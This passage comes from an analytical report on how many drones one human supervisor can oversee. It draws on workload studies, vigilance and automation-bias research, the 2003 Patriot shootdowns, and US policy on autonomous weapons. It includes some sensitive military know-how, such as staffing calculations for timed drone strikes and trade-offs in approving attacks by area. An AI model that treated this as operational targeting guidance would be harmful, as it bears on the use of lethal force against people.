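After a small increase in the number of drones, people gave equal or lower workload ratings. For example, ten drones after eight tended to seem no harder, and sometimes easier, than ten after ten. After a small decrease, ratings were equal or higher, which Hunt and colleagues interpret as effort left over from the larger swarm. These differences mostly disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Small changes had no clear effect on accuracy, but it fell after larger increases and improved after larger decreases.

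Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could bring drones in gradually, or use large changes to "shock" people out of the leftover effort. The evidence is thin. The researchers report no significance tests, and random guessing would get one colour in four right. People may also have stayed close to their last rating when the new clip looked similar, in which case the ratings would lag behind the real workload. Watching coloured dots for seven seconds is also very different from running a mission, and the researchers note that software could often report a lost drone automatically.

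The drop in accuracy after large increases in the number of drones is more useful in practice. Some participants also said they felt panicked when the number jumped. A supervisor who suddenly inherits ten drones from a colleague may therefore need a moment before making any important decision. A gradual handover would be a sensible precaution, though nobody in this study had to take over drones in the middle of a task.

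### One person or a team

An army can also deal with high workload by adding people. In another experiment by Porat and colleagues, experienced Israeli drone operators watched a building through the cameras of simulated aircraft, reporting every vehicle that came or went and tracking suspicious ones. The researchers compared one person controlling two, three or four aircraft with a team that had one person per aircraft.

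Some of the single operators had extra software aids that the teams did not have. With these aids, an operator could make a camera follow a path drawn on the picture or cycle through a list of points, have one aircraft follow another, or steer an aircraft by moving its camera.

| | Team of two, two aircraft | One person, two aircraft | One person with aids, two aircraft | Team of three, three aircraft | One person with aids, three aircraft |
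|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles arriving | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Same vehicle reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Minutes until the mission settled down | 10 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 3.5 |

With two aircraft, one person did about as well as a team of two and got organised faster. The team found the job calm to the point of boredom, while the single operators found it challenging but not overwhelming. With three aircraft, the team missed significantly fewer vehicles than the single operators, but it reported a quarter of the vehicles more than once because its members didn't always know what the others had already seen.

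Everyone struggled with four aircraft. Single operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the video streams. The team of four talked constantly, took a long time to coordinate and sent many duplicate reports. The researchers later designed a display that shows which aircraft has the best view of a target, so that team members can hand targets to one another more easily.

These tests involved only five to eight people at a time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Going from one person to three reduced missed departures from three in 100 to one in 100. Whether that justifies the extra people depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. A unit counting ordinary traffic would probably do better to give the other two people another job, but a unit looking for car bombs might want all three.

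Porat and colleagues conclude that one person does better than a team when the tasks are similar or the areas overlap, and that a team does better otherwise. In another of their experiments, ten experienced operators each used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. In the building test, by contrast, one person with aids managed three aircraft fairly well because all the cameras were pointed at the same place.

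Extra drones can make a single task easier. When the same ten operators followed a moving car through a city, they kept it locked in view 42 percent of the time with two linked aircraft and 31 percent with one. The second aircraft positioned itself automatically, so the operator had to steer only one camera at a time. Many operators set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close-up.

Splitting a job between two people can also help when there is only one machine. Porat and colleagues had six operators work in pairs to send a ground robot along a border fence, with one person driving and the other watching the fence. The pairs missed 3 percent of obstacles and 2 percent of hazards on the fence. Three other operators who did both jobs alone missed 6 percent of obstacles and 5 percent of fence hazards, and took three times as long to spot the fence hazards. But the pairs sometimes stopped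 the robot too late, because the person watching had to tell the driver to brake.

On the day when two supervisors shared a swarm in the OFFSET exercise, they divided the town between them. One felt that this lowered the workload. The other, who also handled the mission plan, felt that it raised the workload because of the extra talk in the room and the need to work out whose commands had caused events near the boundary.

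### Why the results disagree

Adams and colleagues write that the ratio of people to drones is unlikely to limit performance with a system as automated as Wing's. Porat and colleagues found that a fourth video stream was too much for experienced operators, which suggests that the number of drones matters a great deal. Both can be right, because an extra drone meant a different amount of work in each study.

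| Study | Drones or robots for one person | What each one needed from the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porat and colleagues, three separate tasks | 3 | Constant attention to its video | Seven of ten people gave up |
| Porat and colleagues, one building, with aids | 3 | Attention to its video, with help from software | About 3% of vehicles missed |
| Porat and colleagues, health checks with warnings | 15–17 | A look when a warning appeared | People felt they were losing control at about 17 |
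| Xu and colleagues, building inspections | 15 | Help after alerts and lost navigation | Output rose, but awareness fell |
| OFFSET | Up to about 100, some simulated | Help when blocked or out of contact | Overload in 3% of estimates |
| Wing | 76 on average | Nothing individually | No significant change in workload |

Across these studies, people fairly consistently reach their limit at about three drones when they have to interpret each one's video, but can manage ten or more when they only need to respond to problems. That higher limit depends on how often problems occur and how clearly the display shows them. In the health-check study, five aircraft exhausted operators using the original display within an hour, and they couldn't imagine adding a sixth. After a redesign gave each aircraft a single status icon on the map, they managed 15 to 17, although the aircraft were no more autonomous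 than before.

The same study shows how quickly extra duties reduce the number of aircraft an operator can manage. With graphs that helped them find the cause of a fault, operators found causes much faster but managed only ten aircraft, because they were spending their attention on diagnosis, which had been almost impossible without the graphs.

Group commands also save attention, but only while the software behind them works. When OFFSET's software could no longer choose vehicles reliably, the supervisor had to pick them one by one, and workload again depended on the number of vehicles. One person may therefore be able to supervise a large swarm until something goes wrong, and then quickly become overloaded.

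The two studies with the highest numbers are not fully independent. Adams led both, and both used versions of her group's workload software. The researchers also drew on her experience with OFFSET when they chose how fast workload should grow in the Wing model. A test by another group with another method would make the results more convincing. The comparison of drones per person also covers different people, displays and ways of measuring, so it explains the disagreement better than it predicts the limit for any new system.

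### Underload and fatigue

Wing's pilots were closer to having too little to do than too much. Their workload ratings with many drones averaged 18, below the researchers' underload threshold of 20. The lowest possible score was 14. The sensor estimates were higher, but they generally fell from one quiet period to the next.

In the first session, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer to a question about the system's status about two and a half minutes after the forecast changed, because they hadn't noticed the bad weather or hadn't acted on it. Three were still wrong after nearly six minutes. The researchers blame this partly on the briefings before the session, and the pilots did better in the second session, when they had more drones. This is therefore weak evidence that underload caused the delays, but it shows that people can miss a problem even when their workload is comfortable.

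The boundary for underload is also somewhat arbitrary. In the OFFSET study, Adams's group set it at 25 instead of 20. By that standard, the Wing pilots with about 30 drones and 24 bases would count as underloaded in their last quiet period, when their average score was 24.5. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the method differ in other ways.

OFFSET recorded no underload, but its method may have been unable to detect it. Every estimate included the fixed value for visual workload, even when there was little to look at. On 18 November, when the radio network was down, one supervisor rated the workload at 19, while the software estimated it at 34.

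During the visitors' shift, the supervisor's self-rated fatigue rose from two to five out of seven in two hours, even though estimated workload fell after the first 35 minutes. Shifts could last up to three and a half hours. The team was based in a large unheated tent and spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week. The same supervisor said that a shift of more than three hours was about the limit for standing up while wearing the headset, but thought that sitting down would have helped.

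No study here covers a full working day or a week of night shifts. The Wing sessions lasted an hour each, and Hunt and colleagues used clips a few seconds long. The eight-hour screen shifts in the earlier staffing example would go well beyond this evidence. Giving a bored supervisor more drones might keep them alert, but it would also leave them more to handle if several failed at once. Shorter shifts and a colleague who can take over would address both problems, but would require some of the people that the higher control ratio was supposed to save.

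### From delivery to combat

The Wing result applies best to military jobs that resemble delivery. One person might be able to monitor dozens of drones that carry cargo well behind the front, or that fly fixed reconnaissance routes and report only unusual events. The drones would have to be as reliable as Wing's, and someone else would have to study any pictures. The Ukrainian cargo flights described earlier don't yet meet this standard, because a person still flies the last few minutes by hand.

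Attack missions are different, because under management by consent each additional attack drone brings another decision. Software can reduce the number of requests, but those that remain are likely to be the doubtful cases, such as a vehicle that might be an ambulance. In the most similar of these experiments, operators watched for suspicious vehicles, and the practical limit was three aircraft.

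An enemy also tries to make many things go wrong at once. Bad weather affected all of Wing's drones, but a single command dealt with it. Jamming might leave some drones in contact, others lost and a few heading towards friendly troops, so the supervisor would need different commands for each group and might not be able to reach all of them. OFFSET's failing network is the closest case in the research. It produced the longest period of overload in the exercise, even though the person affected was an expert who was in no danger and had a team next door to fix the radios.

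Finally, a combat supervisor may have to keep making decisions because there is no safe way to pause. A Wing pilot can stop deliveries to think, and customers wait longer for their parcels. If a supervisor stops a swarm that is holding off an assault, the enemy keeps advancing, and the circling drones use up their batteries and may be shot down.

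## Noticing errors and stopping an attack

A supervisor who cannot pause a whole swarm may still be able to stop one drone from hitting the wrong target. People who defend using swarms often argue that human judgement still governs the use of force because, even if software finds the targets and flies the drones, a person watches and can call off any strike.

The argument holds only if the person notices the error, understands it, has time to act, has a working link to the drone, and is willing to overrule the software. If each of these five conditions were met nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would be met only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). In battle they would tend to fail together, because jamming that cuts the link also confuses the software and sets off alerts. The safeguard would therefore work badly in a crisis, even though it worked well in quiet conditions.

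### Noticing the error

People are poor at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), a British study prompted by radar operators who missed submarines during long watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step per second, and pressed a key when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour session.

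Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It affects people who know exactly what to look for and have nothing else to do, so simplifying the supervisor's job doesn't eliminate it. A long patrol with reliable drones is the military task most like Mackworth's. Half-hour breaks prevented the decline in his experiments, but a unit needs more supervisors if it rotates them every half-hour.

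Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, a drone supervisor gets an alarm for some problems, such as low batteries, lost satellite signals and approaching aircraft. But software can only raise an alarm about a problem it detects. If it misclassifies an ambulance as an ammunition truck with high confidence, it will display the ambulance as an ordinary target, and the supervisor will have to spot the mistake without an alarm.

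### Understanding what is wrong

An operator can be alert and still not know what is happening. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from software. When the software failed, people who had let it make the decisions understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. The researchers attributed this to people passively receiving answers instead of working them out. This loss of situation awareness can occur within minutes, before anyone is tired or bored.

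More drones make the problem worse. In the FleetScape experiment described earlier, Xu and colleagues hid the display at each pause and asked participants how many drones had stopped working automatically, why, and how many more were likely to do so within a minute.

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many have stopped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Why they have stopped | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
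| How many will stop soon | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Most of the drop in awareness between five and ten drones came from pilots losing track of how many had stopped and why. The six pilots' scores varied widely, so the small rises between ten and 15 drones are probably due to chance. The pilots' ratings of their own awareness also fell, from 7.7 to 6.1 to 4.8, so they seem to have realised they were losing track. A supervisor who realises this can hand some drones to a colleague.

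An early version of the FleetScape display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. This let pilots take control of that drone faster, but they lost their view of the others. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom and kept a small overview map beside the main display. Pilots suggested grouping the drones by building and reporting only faults that the software couldn't fix. The experiment did not compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so it doesn't show how much any of these features improved awareness.

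Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared displays in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England each watched one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone. After about ten seconds, a sound signalled a hazard and up to three other vehicles converged on theirs. The threats could come from eight directions around the car, and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants then reported where the threats had come from and rated their own awareness and workload.

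Each trial used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the threat, or both. With screens alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. The vest raised the drone score to 21.5, with or without the screens, and didn't significantly change workload. Supervisors might therefore benefit from warnings they can feel, since they already have a lot to watch.

These scores measure how aware people felt, not how many threats they located correctly. Wang and colleagues added ratings of attention and understanding, then subtracted ratings of the task's demands, so the vest could raise a score partly by making the task feel easier. Ratings of understanding improved significantly only when people had the vest and the screens together. Participants also knew from the sound when to pay attention and had no deadline for answering, so the experiment didn't test vigilance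 or the ability to stop something in time.

### Six seconds for each decision

Suppose a supervisor directs 20 attack drones that all reach their targets within two minutes. If the supervisor judges each target separately, each decision gets an average of six seconds. In that time the supervisor has to find the right video, look at the target, compare it with its surroundings, check for anyone nearby and press a button. If opening the video takes two seconds, four are left for the other steps.

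If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the supervisor can check four targets out of 20. With *N* drones, *t* seconds per check and *T* seconds in which they all arrive, the number of supervisors needed is:

*Nt*/*T* = (20 × 30)/120 = 5

Each of those five people would have four drones and be busy the whole time. The calculation also assumes that the drones arrive at even intervals. Keeping everyone below the 70 percent limit mentioned earlier would take eight supervisors.

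Now suppose the software identifies targets correctly 95 percent of the time. On average, one of the 20 proposed targets is wrong, and there is a 64 percent chance of at least one error. A supervisor who checks four at random has a one-in-five chance of checking any given error. The software could improve those odds by marking its least certain proposals for checking, but only if the errors tend to be among them.

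Some problems take much longer than 30 seconds. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites an experiment on remote driving in which the average human intervention lasted 161 seconds. Vetoing a strike takes less time than that kind of intervention, but a supervisor who took manual control of one drone for 161 seconds would miss the entire two-minute attack.

One remedy is to spread the attacks out. Nickerson and Skiena imagine robot cars that need a human driver at every roundabout, and show how to space them so that no two cars reach a roundabout at once. Spacing the 20 drones' strikes 30 seconds apart would give the supervisor time to check each target, but the attack would take about ten minutes instead of two. The enemy would have longer to hide or shoot back, and the circling drones would use up their batteries. If something outside the supervisor's control, such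 as traffic, can bunch the vehicles together, Nickerson and Skiena recommend sending them through one at a time.

Another remedy is to let the software do more when the person is busy. Nickerson and Skiena see an irony in this, because people most want a human to decide when a situation is complicated. They write that designers may be "ceding control at the exact instant that human control is needed".

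### Approving an area instead of a target

The supervisor can also make the decision before launch, when things are calmer. They may have ten minutes to decide whether the drones can attack any self-propelled gun in a particular wood during the next 20 minutes. This replaces 20 decisions with one, and the supervisor has time to study the map, consult a lawyer or ask about civilians. However, the supervisor approves a description of the targets without having seen any of them.

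| What the person approves | Decisions for 20 drones | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each target | 20, during the attack | Too little time to check |
| One particular group of targets | One, before launch | The group may scatter or mix with others |
| An area, a class of target and a time limit | One, before launch | The software may misidentify something, or civilians may arrive |

The three limits on the last kind of approval reduce mistakes in two ways. Suppose the drones will come across *n* harmless vehicles and the software mistakes a share *f* of them for guns. The expected number of wrongful attacks is *nf*. With 30 farm vehicles and an error rate of 2 percent, that is 0.6. A smaller area and a shorter time limit both reduce *n*. If the drones come across only ten of the vehicles, the expected number falls to 0.2. Choosing a class of target with a distinctive appearance reduces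 *f*.

A group of targets falls between the other two cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the original approval still allows the swarm to look for them one by one. American policy lets semi-autonomous weapons attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and its examples refer to a particular formation or flotilla. The article suggests that a description as broad as "any armored vehicle" might not qualify.

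Area approval makes the most sense in places where little can change, such as an enemy airfield or a stretch of sea without civilian shipping. In a village, people and vehicles move too much for a decision made 20 minutes earlier to be reliable. A unit could combine the methods by approving an area for clear cases and requiring separate approval for any target near a building or a road. The supervisor would then make fewer decisions during the attack, but they would be the hardest ones.

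### Having a working link

A veto has no effect if the drone can't receive it. In 2006, Draper and colleagues wrote that a disturbed data link leaves the supervisor unable to notice or react to an unexpected situation. Even a working link may carry too little data, so that the supervisor sees the scene as if through a keyhole and misjudges it.

Some gaps in contact are predictable. Nickerson and Skiena measure them by the time it will take to get a message through. If a drone will spend 40 seconds behind a ridge, nobody can call off its attack during that time. A planner can forbid attacks during the gap or position another drone to relay the signal. Planners can't know in advance when an enemy will jam the link, so the drone also needs an instruction for an unexpected loss of contact.

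The safest instruction is to break off the attack when the link fails. Draper and colleagues described a rule of this kind, under which an aircraft must keep working through jamming but may use force only with a human operator's authorisation. But the enemy could then protect any target with a jammer, which onboard tracking is meant to prevent. A commander who wants drones that can attack through jamming has to accept that nobody can recall them at the end of the attack.

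How much this matters depends on the target. In June 2025, during Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian drones struck bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the targets on their screens and that the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the signal. The situation around a parked bomber is unlikely to change in the last few seconds of an attack, but a truck on a road might stop beside a bus, whose passengers the strike could also harm.

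### Being willing to overrule the software

Supervisors may follow a wrong recommendation even when they have time, a link and the correct information. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it with a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right.

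When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong. The sessions were short, and experienced soldiers might do better than students. But the experiment shows that people may not use a reliable source of information even when it is in plain view.

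Automation bias needs different remedies from the other two mechanisms. Rest helps with declining vigilance, and a clearer display can help with lost situation awareness, but neither will necessarily make someone question a confident recommendation. In a later experiment, the same researchers found fewer automation bias errors when people expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Units could also deliberately insert wrong targets during training so supervisors get used to rejecting some.

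A supervisor also has to decide how much doubt is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the target is wrong, *H* the harm of a wrongful attack and *C* the cost of letting a real target go. Stopping the attack is the better choice when:

*p* > *C*/(*H* + *C*)

If hitting an ambulance would be ten times as bad as letting an ammunition truck escape, the supervisor should stop the attack once there is more than a 9 percent chance that the target is an ambulance. A supervisor who waits until they are fairly sure the software is wrong will stop too few attacks. If the suspected target is instead a gun about to fire on friendly troops, letting it escape would be worse, so *C* is higher and a veto requires more doubt.

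Being more willing to overrule software can also lead to mistakes, because human judgement is fallible too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that crew members had reported the aircraft as descending towards the ship while the ship's combat system showed it climbing. A safeguard that relies on human judgement therefore has to give people good information as well as the power to overrule the software.

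### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system is an automated weapon that soldiers have supervised in war. Its computer tracked and classified objects in the air and could launch missiles by itself, while a crew watched and could intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, Patriot's software used the aircraft's flight path and speed to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, probably because of a power failure. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

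The investigators estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the 15 seconds mentioned earlier, so the time available seems to depend on the engagement or on how it is measured. Lack of time was not the only problem. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less than usual about other aircraft in the area. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats more than false alarms. If they had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

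Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought an enemy was targeting him and fired a missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes how a false ballistic missile track appeared on the crew's screens. Their system was in automatic mode, but the launchers were on standby and couldn't fire. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently as a precaution, and as soon as they were, the system fired by itself. The people involved could have prevented this, but they had lost track of what the machine would do next. Researchers call this a mode error, and Xu and colleagues list it among the main dangers when control passes between people and software.

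In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system had substantial success against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but criticised its identification of friendly aircraft and the weak links between units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very low error rate was likely to endanger some aircraft. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

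A swarm supervisor has some advantages over a Patriot crew. A small drone is much slower than a Patriot missile, and some types can circle while a person thinks. Its warhead is smaller, so one mistake will usually kill fewer people. But a Patriot crew dealt with a handful of engagements from a well-equipped position, and all its targets were in the air. A swarm supervisor may face 20 engagements at once over an unreliable link, with targets on the ground among people and vehicles that carry no identification equipment. Harmless objects could also far outnumber targets, as they did over Iraq, because drones in a town may pass hundreds of ordinary vehicles for each enemy one.

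### What American policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* dates the president's signature to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide, though it may soon be out of date.

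According to the Department of Defense's summary, the 2023 directive requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon must also have been shown to work reliably in realistic conditions.

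The directive allows people to exercise judgement before an attack, without requiring them to approve every target or watch every attack. Weapons must finish their attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't do that, it must stop or get further instructions. Just Security notes that in 2016 American diplomats described the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

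The directive requires training and procedures that help operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. These rules address several of the failures in the Patriot cases. But the directive sets no minimum training time, maximum control ratio or minimum decision time, so a unit could formally comply and still leave its supervisor six seconds per target.

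The rules also depend on how the drone is flown. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides remotely. It probably doesn't cover an FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact, but it does cover a drone that picks its own target in an approved area, so replacing operators with supervisors brings more weapons under the directive.

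Other official documents point towards more supervision and less direct control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers future systems.

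Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon follows its own guidance unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample covers ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and not all of them are weapons.

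International law is unlikely to fill the gaps soon. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises reports by Reuters and others, reports that 128 countries agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to "elaborate" rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to a binding treaty.

### Who is responsible when nobody could intervene

Suppose a drone in the 20-drone attack hits an ambulance. According to the log, the supervisor had the target on screen for six seconds, among 19 others, and did not object. People could easily blame the supervisor, who was the last person able to stop the strike. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human often takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

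Responsibility normally depends on what a person knew and could have done. If the supervisor had no realistic chance to recognise the ambulance, failing to veto the attack was not a meaningful choice. The supervisor may still be responsible for earlier decisions, such as drawing the search area too wide, ignoring a report of civilians or taking on more drones than they knew they could handle. A supervisor who realises during the attack that they have lost track should stop any drones they still can.

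The rest of the responsibility belongs to people who had more time to decide than the supervisor did. A commander who approved 20 near-simultaneous attacks with one supervisor chose a plan in which most targets would go unchecked. Others chose the control ratio, accepted the software's error rate or decided how the drones should behave without a communications link. Just Security warns that the law on this is unsettled. In the case of the scattered tank formation, it is unclear whether or how a court could hold the commander who approved the attack on the original group responsible for unlawful attacks on individual vehicles.

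Some critics conclude that autonomous weapons create a gap in which nobody is responsible. One reply is that armed forces can close much of this gap by assigning responsibility before the attack. The order could name the person who approved the area, the class of target, the time limit and the number of drones per supervisor. The record would then show these decisions as well as a supervisor's failure to veto an attack within six seconds. Responsibility would still be unclear in some cases, such as a software fault that no reasonable test would have found.

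The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. If tests show that supervisors can't do this at the planned control ratio, calling the weapon "supervised" is misleading, and the armed force should assess it as one that acts without supervision. A suitable test would insert wrong targets into a realistic exercise with jamming and the full number of drones, then count how many attacks on those targets the supervisor stopped in time.

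## How much skill a supervisor needs

A supervisor's skill partly determines whether they stop a wrong attack in time. Some researchers and companies say automation will let people with a few hours' training direct groups of drones. Some officers, however, expect supervising a swarm to demand more of people than flying did. The two groups are partly describing different skills.

### The threshold and the best performers

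The skill threshold is the minimum training and ability a person needs to do a job acceptably. Lowering it doesn't make everyone equally good. Autofocus lets almost anyone take a sharp photograph, but some people still take much better photographs than others.

An army that needs thousands of supervisors cares mostly about the minimum skill the job requires, because that determines how many recruits qualify and how soon. Making the best people better is a separate task. During the Vietnam War, the US Navy set up Top Gun, a demanding course for pilots who could already fly fighters. An essay in War on the Rocks credits the course with helping to raise the Navy's air-to-air kill ratio from 2:1 to 12:1.

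The job also draws on several skills that people learn separately. Flying skill keeps a drone in the air and on course. Tactical judgement includes knowing whether hitting a lone truck is worth revealing an attack. Planning covers routes, timing and reserves. Fault diagnosis means working out whether a frozen picture comes from a jammer, a hill or a broken transmitter.

A supervisor who approves attacks also needs to know the law on targeting, even when software does the flying. Its main rules are to attack only military targets, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and to take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is.

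### The case for a lower threshold

The argument for a lower skill threshold has three premises: software takes over the flying, learning to fly took up much of an operator's training, and no skill that takes as long to learn replaces it. If all three are true, a supervisor needs less training than an operator.

Several sources suggest that people need little training to operate autonomous drones. CSIS reports that people can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. RUSI's commentary on Britain's swarm plans says that one person could send groups of drones across the battlefield "with minimal operator training". The most ambitious figures are targets from Purdue University's *Problems that AIDA3 is Solving with Advanced AI and Drone Technology* (2024), a flyer for a research project on civil uses such as emergency deliveries. The project aims for operators to become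 proficient in under two hours and for one person to control more than 100 drones.

### Does software take over the flying?

So far, software has taken over the end of an attack more completely than the rest of the flight. Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, still needs a pilot to guide the drone to the area and find the target. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot holds the drone at a steady height and switches on cruise control to keep its height, speed and direction constant until it is past the jammer. Even after software takes over the final approach, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot if the link still works.

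Hitting a moving vehicle with a manually flown drone is especially hard. A pilot who chases a truck from behind has time to react when it turns, but one who meets it head-on has to predict where it will go, and the signal may arrive two or three seconds late. Accounts disagree on whether software has solved this. The makers of two systems claim hits on vehicles moving at 64 and 80 kilometres an hour, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says such drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". The accounts may describe different drones or dates, but an army should see a test on moving vehicles before it shortens its flying course.

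Pasika, a system its maker calls a "cheat code" for operators, automates more of the journey because its drones fly themselves to a chosen area. Hambling's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (2025), a Forbes article, explains that the user switches between the drones' cameras to pick targets. Someone presumably has to fly each drone through its final dive unless it carries a guidance module from another company.

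The makers compare Pasika to a cheat code that gives a player extra ammunition, which fits having more drones better than needing less skill. Co-founder Andriy Chulyk says that flying FPVs by hand often requires "months of training", and his partner Andriy Zvirko claims that Pasika makes operations three to five times as efficient. The article gives no measurements for either claim. Zvirko also says that wider use depends on "training cycles and production capacity", so he too expects users to need training.

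The skill a supervisor needs depends on the hardest task they still have to do, however rarely they do it. If software flies the first 25 minutes of a raid and a pilot flies the last two by hand, the pilot needs almost as much skill as before. The same is true of the Ukrainian cargo flights described earlier, in which the operator takes manual control for the final minutes. The flying skill required drops sharply only when the supervisor never has to take over or can hand the drone to a skilled pilot.

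### What hit rates show about skill

If automation replaces flying skill, automated drones should hit more often, especially when beginners fly them. Published rates show that automated drones do hit more often, but can't show whether beginners gain the most. The rates also vary widely, even for ordinary FPV units. The Irregular Warfare Center cites figures, published online by a Ukrainian drone operator, that put the efficiency of FPV strike units on one part of the front at around 50 to 60 percent in February 2026, far above what operators told CSIS.

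| Drones and pilots | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FPVs, typical pilots | 10–15% | CSIS, from interviews |
| FPVs, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | CSIS, from interviews |
| FPVs, one team's sorties | 43% | Jajcay, own count |
| FPV units in one sector, February 2026 | About 50–60% | Irregular Warfare Center, from an operator's data |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | About 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews |

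Units may count successes differently, and some units in the February figures may already have had guidance modules. The estimated benefit of autonomous navigation also depends heavily on the baseline. CSIS starts from a success rate of 10 to 20 percent and concludes that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. If a good unit already succeeds half the time, a rate of 80 percent makes success only 1.6 times as likely.

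A higher hit rate also doesn't prove that the job needs less skill, because much of the improvement may come from drones surviving jamming. In Jajcay's count, 43 percent of sorties succeeded, enemy jamming stopped 31 percent, and other interference and failed charges accounted for about 16 percent. If these groups don't overlap, all other causes, including missed targets, crashes into trees and dead batteries, account for only about 10 percent.

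Perfect flying would therefore have raised this team's success rate from 43 percent to at most about 53 percent. Getting through enemy jamming could have raised it to as much as 74 percent. An experienced pilot may know how to avoid some jamming, so this calculation probably understates what skill contributes. CSIS's figures suggest a larger role for skill, since highly skilled pilots do about three times as well as typical ones.

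Testing whether automation narrows that gap would require comparing beginners and experts who use the same guidance module. CSIS's interviewees gave one range for all users. If beginners with the module hit 70 percent of the time and experts 80 percent, the module would have nearly closed the gap. If beginners hit 40 percent of the time and experts 90 percent, skill would still matter, but the average could be just as high if enough of the users were experts.

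### Was flying the costly part of training?

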